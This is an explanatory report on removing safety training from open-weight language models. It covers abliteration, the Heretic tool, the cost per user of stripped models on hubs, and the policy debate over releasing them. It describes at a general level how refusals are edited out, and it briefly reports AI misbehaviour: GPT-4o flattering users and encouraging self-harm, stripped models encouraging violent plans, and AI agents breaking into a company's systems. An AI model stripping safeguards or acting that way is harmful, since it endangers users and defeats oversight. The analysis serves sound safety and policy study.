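# Free weight-editing tools, public model hubs and the difficulty of misusing language models

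## What protects a released model and what it costs to remove

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computer, change it and pass it on. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. The weights of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude are unpublished, so people can use those models only through services that their developers control.

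The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed, says that open weights help people adapt models to under-resourced languages, examine them independently, and work on sensitive data without it leaving their own machines. But most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can undo that training far more easily than a customer of a closed service can.

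Anyone can upload and download models on model hubs such as Hugging Face, and software on code hosts such as GitHub. Free programs on code hosts now remove safeguards automatically, and hubs carry thousands of stripped models, which are open-weight models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed (uploaders usually call them "uncensored"). How much this matters depends on what the safeguards prevented and what other obstacles someone with bad intentions faces in getting a working model.

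### Weights, refusals and filters

A language model computes its output by combining its input with stored numbers, called weights, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training on many examples sets the values of the weights, according to a 2024 report on open weights by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. The larger of the two gpt-oss models has 116.8 billion weights, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Anyone who downloads it gets the weights and a description of how to compute with them. People often call such models "open source", though most developers keep the training data and training code private.

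After a model has learned to write, its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, such as those for illicit advice. This training adjusts the same weights that store the model's French and algebra, and the download contains no separate list of forbidden topics. Every copy of the model therefore includes the refusals, and anyone who has a copy can edit the weights that produce them.

A filter is a separate program that the company runs on its own servers alongside the model. One filter may check the user's request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. The company can also monitor an account over weeks, limit its use or close it. A customer who talks the model out of a refusal still has to get past these safeguards, and has no access to the machines they run on.

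Developers can publish filters together with an open-weight model, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think that they should. But a user who runs the model at home can simply leave the filter switched off. OpenAI warns businesses that build on gpt-oss that they may need to add safeguards of their own to match the protections on its hosted service. Once the weights are out, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) put it in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. (Knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data is a partial exception.)

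Anyone who has a model's weights can change them to suppress its refusals. One of several ways to do this is abliteration, a recent technique that free tools now automate.

Users have also got forbidden answers out of closed models with cleverly worded prompts, including requests in the form of poems, as reported in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Researchers have even removed a closed model's protections through the customisation service that its developer sold. A company that discovers such a trick can patch its service for everyone that week, but a developer cannot patch the edited copies of an open model that people already have.

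### Why a developer cannot take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, according to Casper and colleagues, was downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of release that it would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access if attackers retrained the model for harm.

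A host can delete a model's download page, but people who already have copies can upload them elsewhere or pass them on directly. The French developer Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model without such a page, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users fetch pieces of a file from each other and no single party is in charge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes removal from the large platforms as a significant obstacle for casual malicious users, though it expects motivated ones to find a copy.

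Updates are limited in a similar way, because each user decides whether to install the corrected version a developer publishes. People who want a safer product may well install it, but someone who wants to exploit the fault has good reason to keep the old file.

The developer also cannot see how people use a model on their own machines, so it cannot spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident to a source. Tse and colleagues list some substitutes: watermarks in a model's output, fingerprints that link a modified model to its parent, monitoring of publicly posted derivatives, and inference from the abuse that companies detect on comparable closed services. They concede that these do not fully make up for the lost visibility.

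Much of what companies publish about abuse of closed models comes from their own monitoring, and no such monitoring exists for a model running on somebody's laptop. With open weights, a lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence that misuse is rare than it would be with a hosted service.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) borrows from Kapoor and colleagues a list of five properties that set open-weight models apart. People want open weights because they offer wider access, greater scope for customisation and the ability to run a model locally. But publishing the weights also means that the developer can't withdraw access or monitor use, so it would be hard to keep the advantages without these drawbacks.

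### The parts of the barrier

The difficulty of misusing an open model depends on several things. A person who wants a model that answers harmful requests needs the weights, a method for removing the refusals, the skill and computing power to apply it, and a machine to run the result. They also have to accept some risk of being noticed.

Obtaining the weights is by far the largest obstacle to misusing a closed model, because an outsider would have to steal them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. An open model's weights only need to be downloaded. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so publishing the weights gives outsiders the one component that almost none of them could produce alone.

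**Method and skill.** Researchers have openly published methods for removing safeguards, but the skill to use them was once scarce. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that the work used to require senior data scientists at leading laboratories, and that it now takes only a laptop of about $400 and an internet connection. His company sells safety testing, which is a reason for some caution, but Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago made much the same point to the *Financial Times*. A later section covers measurements of how far automated tools have lowered the skill required.

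The computing needed to remove a model's safety training costs little compared with training the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters (here, the same as its weights) for under $200 of computing. Llama 2 is now several generations old.

**Running the result.** This depends almost entirely on the size of the model, and the memory calculation below deals with it.

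Misuse is less likely to be noticed on a private machine, where nobody else reads the requests, than on a hosted service, where the company can read them and connect them to an account. Downloading a model does leave a trace with the host. Hugging Face can give paying organisations logs of requests for their models, including the country, region and a scrambled identifier for the user or IP address. These logs can show that somebody downloaded a file, but not what they later asked the model.

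Different people face different parts of this barrier. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who do not alter weights and rely on what they find ready-made; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors comparable to a developer's own staff. They rightly emphasize what passes between these groups more than any single group. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then use without the method, skill or computing power the removal required.

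### The cost per user

This sharing of costs is easy to write down. Let *F* be the one-off cost of removing the safeguards from a model, and *N* the number of people who end up using the result. Let *d* be the cost to each of them of finding and downloading it, and *r* the cost of running it. All four can include the value of people's time, except *N*, which is a head count. The group as a whole spends *F* + *N*(*d* + *r*), so each user bears

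**F/N + d + r**

A person who does the removal alone has *N* = 1 and bears all of *F*. A tool that automates the removal lowers *F*. A hub lowers *d*, and it raises *N* because more people find the same stripped model.

Heretic, for example, is a free program on GitHub that automates the removal. In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a 2026 *Financial Times* report published in The Irish Times, Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. That is an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. If each removal cost $200, the upper bound from the Llama 2 experiment, the cost per download would be a little over 5 cents.

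The $200 figure is an assumption, and it could be too low because it covers computing but not labour. It could also be too high, since it comes from a different technique and an older model. The *Financial Times* used Heretic to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, so that kind of removal may cost close to nothing.

The number of downloads needs even more care because it counts requests, not people. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for certain files adds one to the total, even if it only asks for information about a file without fetching it. A user who copies a whole collection of compressed versions of a model can count more than once. Download figures "are not deduplicated by user", according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. Automated software inflates them further. In *Economies of Open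 Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) give the example of a popular program whose routine self-tests repeatedly fetch a small model that hardly anyone uses. For their study of the hub, they counted at most one download per user per day.

Download counts can also understate use, because they miss copies shared outside the hub and one downloaded copy can serve many people if its owner gives others access. The counts also come from Weidmann himself, who gave them to a newspaper and has an interest in his program's success. WXXI News reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, made with various tools, so 3,500 is at least a plausible order of magnitude, but nothing comparable supports the 13 million figure.

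The table below shows how much these doubts matter. It lists *F/N*, each user's share of the removal cost, for three values of *F* and three guesses at the number of downloads per person.

| Cost of removal (*F*) | Every download is a person (*N* = 3,700) | One in ten is (*N* = 370) | One in a hundred is (*N* = 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | half a cent | 5 cents | 54 cents |
| $200 | 5 cents | 54 cents | $5.41 |
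| $20,000 | $5.41 | $54 | $541 |

The $20,000 row represents weeks of a specialist's time. Even at that cost, the share is a few dollars if the download figures are roughly right. It becomes a serious expense only when *F* is high and the audience is tiny.

Downloads are probably spread very unevenly around the average of 3,700. Longpre and colleagues found that models with fewer than 200 downloads made up more than half of the 1.88 million models on the hub but only 2.4% of all downloads. If stripped models follow the same pattern, a few are very popular and most are rarely downloaded. At $200 a removal, a model with 20 users costs $10 per user, but most users are using the popular models, for which the cost per user is much lower.

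Once thousands of people share a stripped model, lowering *F* further saves each of them almost nothing. A drop from $200 to $20, for example, saves less than 5 cents per user. A better tool still matters to someone who wants to strip a model privately, or who wants a model that nobody has yet uploaded in stripped form. It also shortens the time between a model's release and the appearance of a stripped version. Weidmann says that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

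The other consequence is that, for people who download a model, nearly all the remaining difficulty lies in *d* and *r*. The section on hubs covers the path from upload to laptop, which determines *d*.

The formula leaves out the risk of being noticed, unless one puts a price on that risk and adds it to *d* or *r*. It also assumes that the stripped model works as well as the original. Most importantly, it covers only the cost of having a model that answers, not the cost of doing harm with the answers, which may be far larger.

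### Memory and the cost of running a model

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights generally have to fit into the memory of the machine. The space they take up, in bytes, is

**parameters × bits / 8**

where "bits" is the number of binary digits that store each weight, and the 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. Developers commonly work with 16 bits. Anyone can convert the published weights to a lower precision, often 4 bits, at some cost in quality, and the result is a compressed copy. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 GB and a model with a trillion needs about 500 GB.

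| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

The last row is the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was the largest open-weight language model as of July 2026.

The formula roughly matches OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss-120b. The model has 116.8 billion parameters, most of which OpenAI stores at 4.25 bits each. At 4.25 bits for every parameter, the formula gives 62 GB, while the published file is about 65 GB. If the 2.1 billion parameters that OpenAI did not compress take 16 bits each, the formula also gives 65 GB. The formula gives only the minimum memory a machine needs, since a running model needs more for the text it is processing.

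OpenAI says this model fits on a single data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, and that its smaller sibling, with 20.9 billion parameters, runs on systems with as little as 16 GB. Many people already own a computer with that much memory, and for them *r* is little more than electricity and time.

How far gpt-oss-20b falls short of the larger gpt-oss-120b depends on the task. In OpenAI's tests, the smaller model scored 92.1% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 95.8% for the larger one. The gap was wider on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, at 71.5% against 80.1%. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on knowledge-heavy tasks to its size. So the models that cost almost nothing to run can reason rather well but know less, which matters for any misuse that depends on specialist knowledge.

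At the other end of the table, *r* is a real obstacle, and a free removal tool does not reduce the 500 GB requirement. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that the added risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

People can rent that much memory from a cloud company by the hour instead of buying a server. Renting brings back some of the risk of being noticed, because the cloud company holds an account and a payment record. The NTIA noted in 2024 that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how much legal measures such as takedown requests can achieve. When someone runs a small model on a laptop, there is no cloud company to notice the use or receive a takedown request.

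## Three views of where the barrier lies

People who build, study or police open-weight models disagree about what still stands in the way of misuse, and so about who should act.

The **access view** holds that the public used to be protected by the difficulty of obtaining a model that never refuses, and that companies that distribute models should help restore this protection, which has mostly disappeared. On the **release view**, protection can't be added after the weights are published, so the developer has to build it into the model beforehand or decide not to publish. On the **use view**, the freedom to modify models is worth keeping, and society should judge a model by what people do with it and how much harm it adds beyond what would happen anyway.

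None of the people quoted below calls for a ban on open-weight models, and several of them hold parts of two views.

### The access view

Adam Hadley, who founded and runs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, argues that a stripped model on a private computer is accessible, cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt. It also involves no account, no log of requests and no provider who could cut the user off. Scholars who doubt that AI will transform terrorism usually point out that terrorists have tended to favour technology with the first four qualities, and Hadley agrees with nearly all of this. So the more terrorists prefer accessible technology, the more it matters that stripped models are on the same public sites as the originals and are as easy to download.

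Sceptics also say people could find the same information with a search engine. Hadley thinks they picture a single disclosure that makes a harmless person dangerous. He worries more about people who radicalise on their own, for whom many small nudges over a long exchange may add up. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counter-terrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, has a similar concern. In an NPR report carried by WXXI News, he said some abliterated models respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement, and asked what that might do to someone with no other social connection.

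Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago said in the *Financial Times* report in The Irish Times that stripping out safety features might once have taken "a more informed and persistent actor", and that it is now much easier for the average person. An obstacle that takes persistence to overcome can prevent a lot of harm if most potential misusers would give up. In April 2026 members of the US House of Representatives watched NCITE demonstrate abliterated models, and one member, Andy Ogles, said he was frightened by how readily available such software was. According to WXXI News, Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024, roughly a tenth of the 2026 figure.

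If availability is the problem, the suppliers of models are the natural people to address it. Hadley wants obligations for companies along the whole supply chain, from those that provide infrastructure to the hubs and the inference providers, which run models on their own machines and sell access to them. He thinks inference providers in particular could check on customers who run stripped models at scale.

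This matters most for the largest models, which few people can run at home. Hadley calls their size a logistics barrier, which falls once someone with enough machines offers a stripped version as a service. Such a service should be easier to find than a program on a laptop. Public uploads are visible too. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) notes that changes to a model may be hard to monitor unless the person who made them uploads the result. The upload is therefore one of the few moments when others can see a stripped model and act on it.

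Noam Schwartz of Alice, which sells safety testing, agrees with Hadley's diagnosis. He told NPR, in the report on WXXI News, that everybody can now run a state-of-the-art model and use it "for great things and terrible things". But he also told the *Financial Times* that the genie was out of the bottle and that society needed to prepare, which suggests he is less hopeful that anyone can make misuse difficult again.

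It is uncertain whether hosts could restore this barrier. Casper and colleagues say that hubs can struggle to identify and remove models that violate their policies, and Philipp Emanuel Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available in case hubs take abliterated models down. Supporters of the access view can accept both points. In the cost per user, *F/N* + *d* + *r*, a takedown raises *d*, the effort of finding a copy, and probably lowers *N*, the number of people who share *F*. Determined people will make the extra effort, but supporters of this view bet that many others will not.

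### The release view

For holders of the release view, the central fact is that a takedown doesn't remove the copies people already have. Casper and colleagues add that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that tamper resistance can at most make this onerous.

They sort the technical options into five groups. Before full publication, a developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model so that its safeguards are harder to remove, attack its own model to see what a malicious user could get out of it, and release the model in stages. The fifth option, tracing copies and their modifications, comes after publication and mainly helps researchers study how models spread.

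Staged release keeps the decision reversible for longer. A developer might first give access to a small group of testers, or let users run part of the model while the rest stays on the developer's server. The developer can then watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. Splitting a model slows it down, though, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

Casper and colleagues argue that an honest assessment of an open-weight model has to include attempts to tamper with it, because users will try. As far as they know, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it before release by training it for harm. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025, trained the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially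 more dangerous than existing models, and published it. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. The three writers object that each developer decides alone, and they want shared standards that set clear thresholds for open release.

The TamperBench team, which built a tool to test how well safeguards withstand changes to a model, was able to tamper with all 21 open-weight models it examined. Saad Hossain, who led the study, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defences do not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a model stays safe once anyone can modify it. His colleague Sirisha Rambhatla adds that the consequences of removing safeguards grow as models become more powerful. If both are right, the decision to publish a leading model becomes more consequential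 as models improve.

Google and a person close to Meta both locate the protection in a decision that the company makes before publishing a model. Google told the *Financial Times* that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its own models undergo rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but the person close to the company said, according to The Irish Times, that it assesses its models' capabilities before release. Meta does not publish versions that it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. The companies do the testing themselves, and an outsider cannot tell from these statements whether the testers tried to remove the safeguards.

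In a July 2026 company statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He rejects the idea that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he fears, a capable model could help an attacker quickly, while defending a population against a new pathogen would take years at best. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he was responding partly to accusations that Anthropic, which sells closed models, wants to shield them from competition. He also opposes barring US businesses from using open-weight models, because he thinks the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

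The release view is of little use for models that are already public. It also depends on the decisions of competing developers. If one company holds a model back and another publishes an equivalent a month later, the first company has delayed public access to such a model by a month.

### The use view

Weidmann regards a language model as a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. He told NPR, in a report that WXXI News carried, that models are tools, so it follows that criminals use them. He objects mainly to the power of a very small set of companies to decide what a model may say, which he thinks creates a stifling intellectual climate. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he argues, they will "lock in power structure forever".

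Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make a more moderate version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that the developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable, and that this decision matters more as people rely more on such models for information and communication. With open weights, other developers can set different limits. Kapoor and colleagues favour many people setting limits, whereas Weidmann prefers models without any. The paper has 25 authors, including employees of Hugging Face, GitHub and Meta, which all have an interest in open models.

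Some people need a model that does not refuse. A security researcher studying how an attack works has to ask the same questions as an attacker, and a refusal stops the research. Schwartz accepts that stripped models have legitimate uses in cybersecurity and in catching criminals, and Hunter says police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Kapoor and colleagues mention social scientists who used models without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including when they are abusive.

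Defenders may also need open weights because nobody else controls their access to them. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, points to Hugging Face, which turned to open models when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. He says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Hugging Face could not access sufficiently capable frontier models.

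Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the broadest statement in favour of open weights. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, GitHub and Hugging Face. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but asks for protections tied to demonstrated harms. It also argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a single company would miss. Many of the signatories sell computing, hosting or software for open models. The letter defends publishing weights but says little about removing safeguards, so it gives Weidmann less support than the number of signatories suggests.

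The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes the libertarian case that the greater danger at present is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty.

If the weights stay free, responsibility moves to the people who use them. Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA wrote joint guidance for businesses on this basis, reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They say that an AI system's risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, not on openness alone. A bank or a hospital can follow that advice and add its own safeguards, but somebody who wants to do harm will not. For that person, the use view relies on criminal law and on defences elsewhere, such as email filters that catch a phishing message whoever wrote it. These have to work after the model has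 answered, because nobody sees what happens on a private machine.

### Marginal risk as a standard of proof

Holders of the use view usually ask for evidence of marginal risk, the harm that a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. For a given kind of misuse, it is a subtraction:

**marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it**

Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps:

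1. Name the threat, who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because they knew of no evidence that anyone had succeeded with open models, attackers already had good tools, and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent, because earlier tools took more skill and people had already used open image models to make such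 pictures in vast numbers, with clear harm to the victims.

The result on software flaws is from February 2024 and may be out of date. It depends on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic was reporting by April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. WXXI News cites an estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones. These reports don't show that the marginal risk is now high, since defenders have better models too, but someone would have to reassess it.

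The added risk from publishing a model's weights depends on what it is compared with. The NTIA report, which drew on 332 public comments, sets three conditions: the risk must be greater than that from the same kind of model with closed weights, from other technology such as search engines, and from open models that are already out. The last condition matters most for proposals to restrict publication.

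To see how far the baselines can differ, suppose that phishing causes 100 units of harm a year with no language models, 108 with closed models only, 114 with closed models and today's open-weight models, and 115 after one more open model comes out.

| Compared with | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|
| A world without language models | 15 |
| A world with only closed models | 7 |
| Everything already released | 1 |

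The relevant figure for deciding whether to restrict the new model is 1. But if ten developers each publish such a model in turn, each can truthfully say that it added only 1 unit, even though the yearly harm rises by 10. Özcan and colleagues make a related complaint about OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with models already available, which is that the baseline keeps changing. The NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

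The same holds for stripped models. The first stripped copy of a capable new model might add a good deal of risk, while the fiftieth adds almost none. A host that required proof of marginal risk before each takedown would have trouble justifying removing any single copy, even if removing all fifty would help.

Another question is who has to prove that open weights increase the risk of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They say that this does not make the studies wrong, but that the studies cannot demonstrate an increased risk on their own. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the US government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence and preserve the option of restricting some of them later. The agency thought the evidence available in 2024 could not establish either that restrictions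 were warranted or that they never would be.

For the most capable models, holders of the release view would put the burden on the developer. Their best argument comes from the NTIA itself, which warned that evidence of a serious risk might arise only after developers had released the models that pose it. A release, unlike a delay, cannot be reversed. This seems a strong reason to demand more evidence before publication when the possible harm is very large. It is a weaker reason when the likely harm is a few more scams, because delay has drawbacks too. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover risks that nobody has thought of.

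Mandatory testing before release would provide some of the evidence earlier. But such tests mostly measure what a model can do. They cannot measure its marginal risk, which is how much harm it would add in a world with spam filters, police and other models.

### Where the views overlap

Besides his proposals for distributors, Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before publishing a model and to report what happened. In line with the release view, he thinks that if the removal works and the model is highly capable, a controlled release or none may be the right response. He also counts open models among the most valuable developments in the field and says he is not arguing against publishing weights.

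Kapoor and colleagues accept some control of distribution. They consider it infeasible to stop the spread of general image models, many of which run on a phone or laptop, but they call a crackdown on the distribution of models tailored to making non-consensual sexual images "feasible and warranted". Four of them (Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Peter Henderson) later co-wrote the list of safeguards by Casper and colleagues. The two papers are compatible, since a person can ask for better evidence of harm and still want developers to build better safeguards in the meantime.

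Google and Meta signed the open letter, and they defended themselves to the *Financial Times* by citing their own checks before release. Rambhatla, whose team broke the safeguards of every model it tested, calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability".

The emphasis varies even within Anthropic. Amodei agrees with much of the open letter and writes in his company statement that testing should determine whether open models pose an increased risk. Guillaume Princen, the company's head of international, said that they carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews. That claim is easy to defend if it means that a developer has fewer ways to respond after release, but it needs evidence if it means that open models cause more harm.

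### Five disputed questions

The disagreement is about five questions, and evidence can help answer some more than others. Most of the people above have not made explicit predictions, so the table lists the answers one would expect if each view were right.

| Question | Access view | Release view | Use view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the tools change? | A great deal, because people without skill can now remove safeguards | Mainly the delay, because skilled people could always remove them | They made a legitimate freedom easier to use, mostly for lawful purposes |
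| What do hubs add? | Most of the audience, so takedowns noticeably reduce casual misuse | Convenience, since copies survive a takedown | Access for researchers and hobbyists, who lose most from takedowns |
| Can safeguards survive editing? | Not well enough to do without control of distribution | Trained refusals cannot, but keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model may work | Perhaps at some cost to usefulness, and defences outside the model matter more |
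| Do stripped models add to harm? | Yes, mostly through people who would otherwise have given up | Perhaps little so far, but possibly a great deal as models improve | Little for most kinds of misuse, with exceptions such as sexual images |
| Whom should the law reach? | Hubs, inference providers and others who distribute models | Developers, before they publish | People who cause harm |

The speed of the tools cannot settle the question in the first row, because all sides can accept that removal is now quick. Knowing who uses the tools would help more. If most users could not have done the removal by hand, that would support the access view. Otherwise, the tools have mostly saved specialists some time.

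After a host removes a popular stripped model, total downloads may fall or users may move to another copy. Observing which happens would help show how much hubs matter.

Research on tamper resistance bears indirectly on the release view. A safeguard that reliably survived editing would show that protection can be built into the model. If no safeguard survives, the case for deciding before publication becomes stronger, and so does the case for controlling distribution.

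A list of crimes involving stripped models shows that criminals use them. Showing that the models added to the harm would also require evidence of what the same people would have done with a search engine, an ordinary chatbot or nothing. Such evidence is hard to get when people use the models on private machines, so the next few studies are unlikely to settle the dispute over who bears the burden of proof.

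The question of law depends partly on values and partly on whom a government can find. Hubs and leading developers are few and have known addresses, though not all in one country. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's participation. People who misuse a model may be anywhere, and the authorities may learn of them only after they have done harm.

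## How much automated tools have lowered the difficulty

Removing a model's safeguards was cheap even before anyone automated it, but it took expertise. Lermen and colleagues did it in an experiment for under $200. 10a Labs, an AI security company, traced models stripped of their safeguards across Hugging Face and GitHub. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that until November 2025, removing safeguards required a working knowledge of a model's internals and enough programming skill to alter them.

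Before Heretic's release, the skill of removing a model's safeguards was uncommon, but hundreds of people had it. 10a Labs found roughly 640 producers from that period, meaning people or groups who removed safeguards from models and published the results. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, published in October 2025, drew on 8,608 repositories of models with altered safeguards. (A repository is a hub page that holds one model's files.) In that study, the altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unaltered ones.

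Before Heretic appeared on GitHub in late 2025, an unskilled person could download a model that already answered most harmful requests, but needed help to remove the refusals from a model of their own choice, such as one just released. Heretic reduced that work to a single command, and its users don't need to understand what it does to the weights.

### Before and after Heretic

10a Labs counted about 89 newly stripped models a month on Hugging Face from January 2024 to October 2025. Over the next four and a half months, the average was about 338 a month, nearly four times as many. Both figures exclude compressed copies of models that somebody else had stripped.

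Heretic quickly became popular. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's newly stripped models. Its share was 54% in early 2026.

Heretic's users were also more likely to publish more than one model. Only 48.7% stopped after one, compared with 69–75% of people who stripped models by training them further. The real difference is probably larger, because Heretic's users had had only a few months to publish a second model, while some of the others had had two years. One producer used Heretic on 72 model families in 79 days, a pace that would be hard to keep up by hand.

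The number of known producers rose from about 640 to at least 1,055. A running total can only go up, so the rate of increase is more informative. Based on 10a Labs' figures, the average was about 29 new producers a month before Heretic and about 92 a month afterwards.

Many of these newcomers apparently did not use Heretic. The tool accounts for about 820 of the roughly 1,520 models that appeared after its release. Its users published an average of 4.6 models each, so there were about 180 of them. Even if all 180 were newcomers, they would be fewer than half of the 415 additional producers. The rest either used other methods or used Heretic without mentioning it.

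### How much of the rise Heretic caused

10a Labs had no comparison group, such as a second hub whose users lacked Heretic, so the before-and-after figures combine the tool's effect with the effects of everything else that changed over the same period.

An average over 22 months hides any trend. If output had grown steadily from 30 models a month in January 2024 to 148 in October 2025, the average would still be 89, but the same trend would have produced about 164 a month over the following period without any new tool. In that case, Heretic would have doubled output, and the rest of the apparent fourfold rise would have come from growth already under way.

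The supply of models to strip also grew. Chinese models were the basis of 1% of new stripped models in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen family. That shift came before Heretic, and developers kept publishing new models after it. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open models between November 2023 and March 2026. Some of the people who became interested in open models in these years would have wanted stripped ones even without Heretic.

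Based on 10a Labs' numbers, if Heretic accounted for 55.5% of November's output, other methods produced about 106 models that month, more than the old monthly average of 89. If Heretic's share stayed near 54% over the whole period after its release, other methods produced about 155 models a month. Heretic cannot directly explain an increase in models made without it, though publicity about the tool may have encouraged people to try other methods.

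Any estimate of Heretic's effect depends on what one assumes would have happened without it. The table compares the actual output of 338 models a month with four possible outcomes without Heretic.

| Assumption about a world without Heretic | Models a month without it | Extra models a month due to Heretic | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output stays at the old average | 89 | 249 | 3.8 |
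| Output stays at November's level for other methods | 106 | 232 | 3.2 |
| Other methods grow just as they did | 155 | 183 | 2.2 |
| As in the row above, and people make half of the Heretic models by other means | 247 | 91 | 1.4 |

The last row probably understates the tool's effect, since few people would strip dozens of models by hand. The first row doesn't account for any other growth. A rough doubling seems the most defensible estimate, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

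The figures are uncertain partly because 10a Labs relied on what uploaders wrote about their models, and sorted the results with an AI model without checking its accuracy against human judgement. For 21% of the stripped models, the uploaders' labels did not indicate the method, and for another 17% they mentioned abliteration but no particular tool. Some of these models may well have come from Heretic, which would raise its share. 10a Labs also dated each model by its day of publication and missed models uploaded in 2024 but deleted before the search, so it may have undercounted uploads in the early months.

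### What other counts add

WXXI News reported a tenfold rise in abliterated models between 2024 and 2026 but gave no figure for 2025, so it is unclear how much of the increase came after Heretic. Growth was also bound to look steep because the technique was new, and NCITE (2026) reports that no abliterated model existed in 2023. Some of the increase must have come from abliteration replacing older ways of stripping models of their safeguards. According to WXXI News, NCITE's researchers found that abliterated models now outnumber those stripped by other methods.

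| Source | Date of the count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCITE | 2023 | Abliterated models | 0 |
| WXXI News | 2024 | Abliterated models | About 600 |
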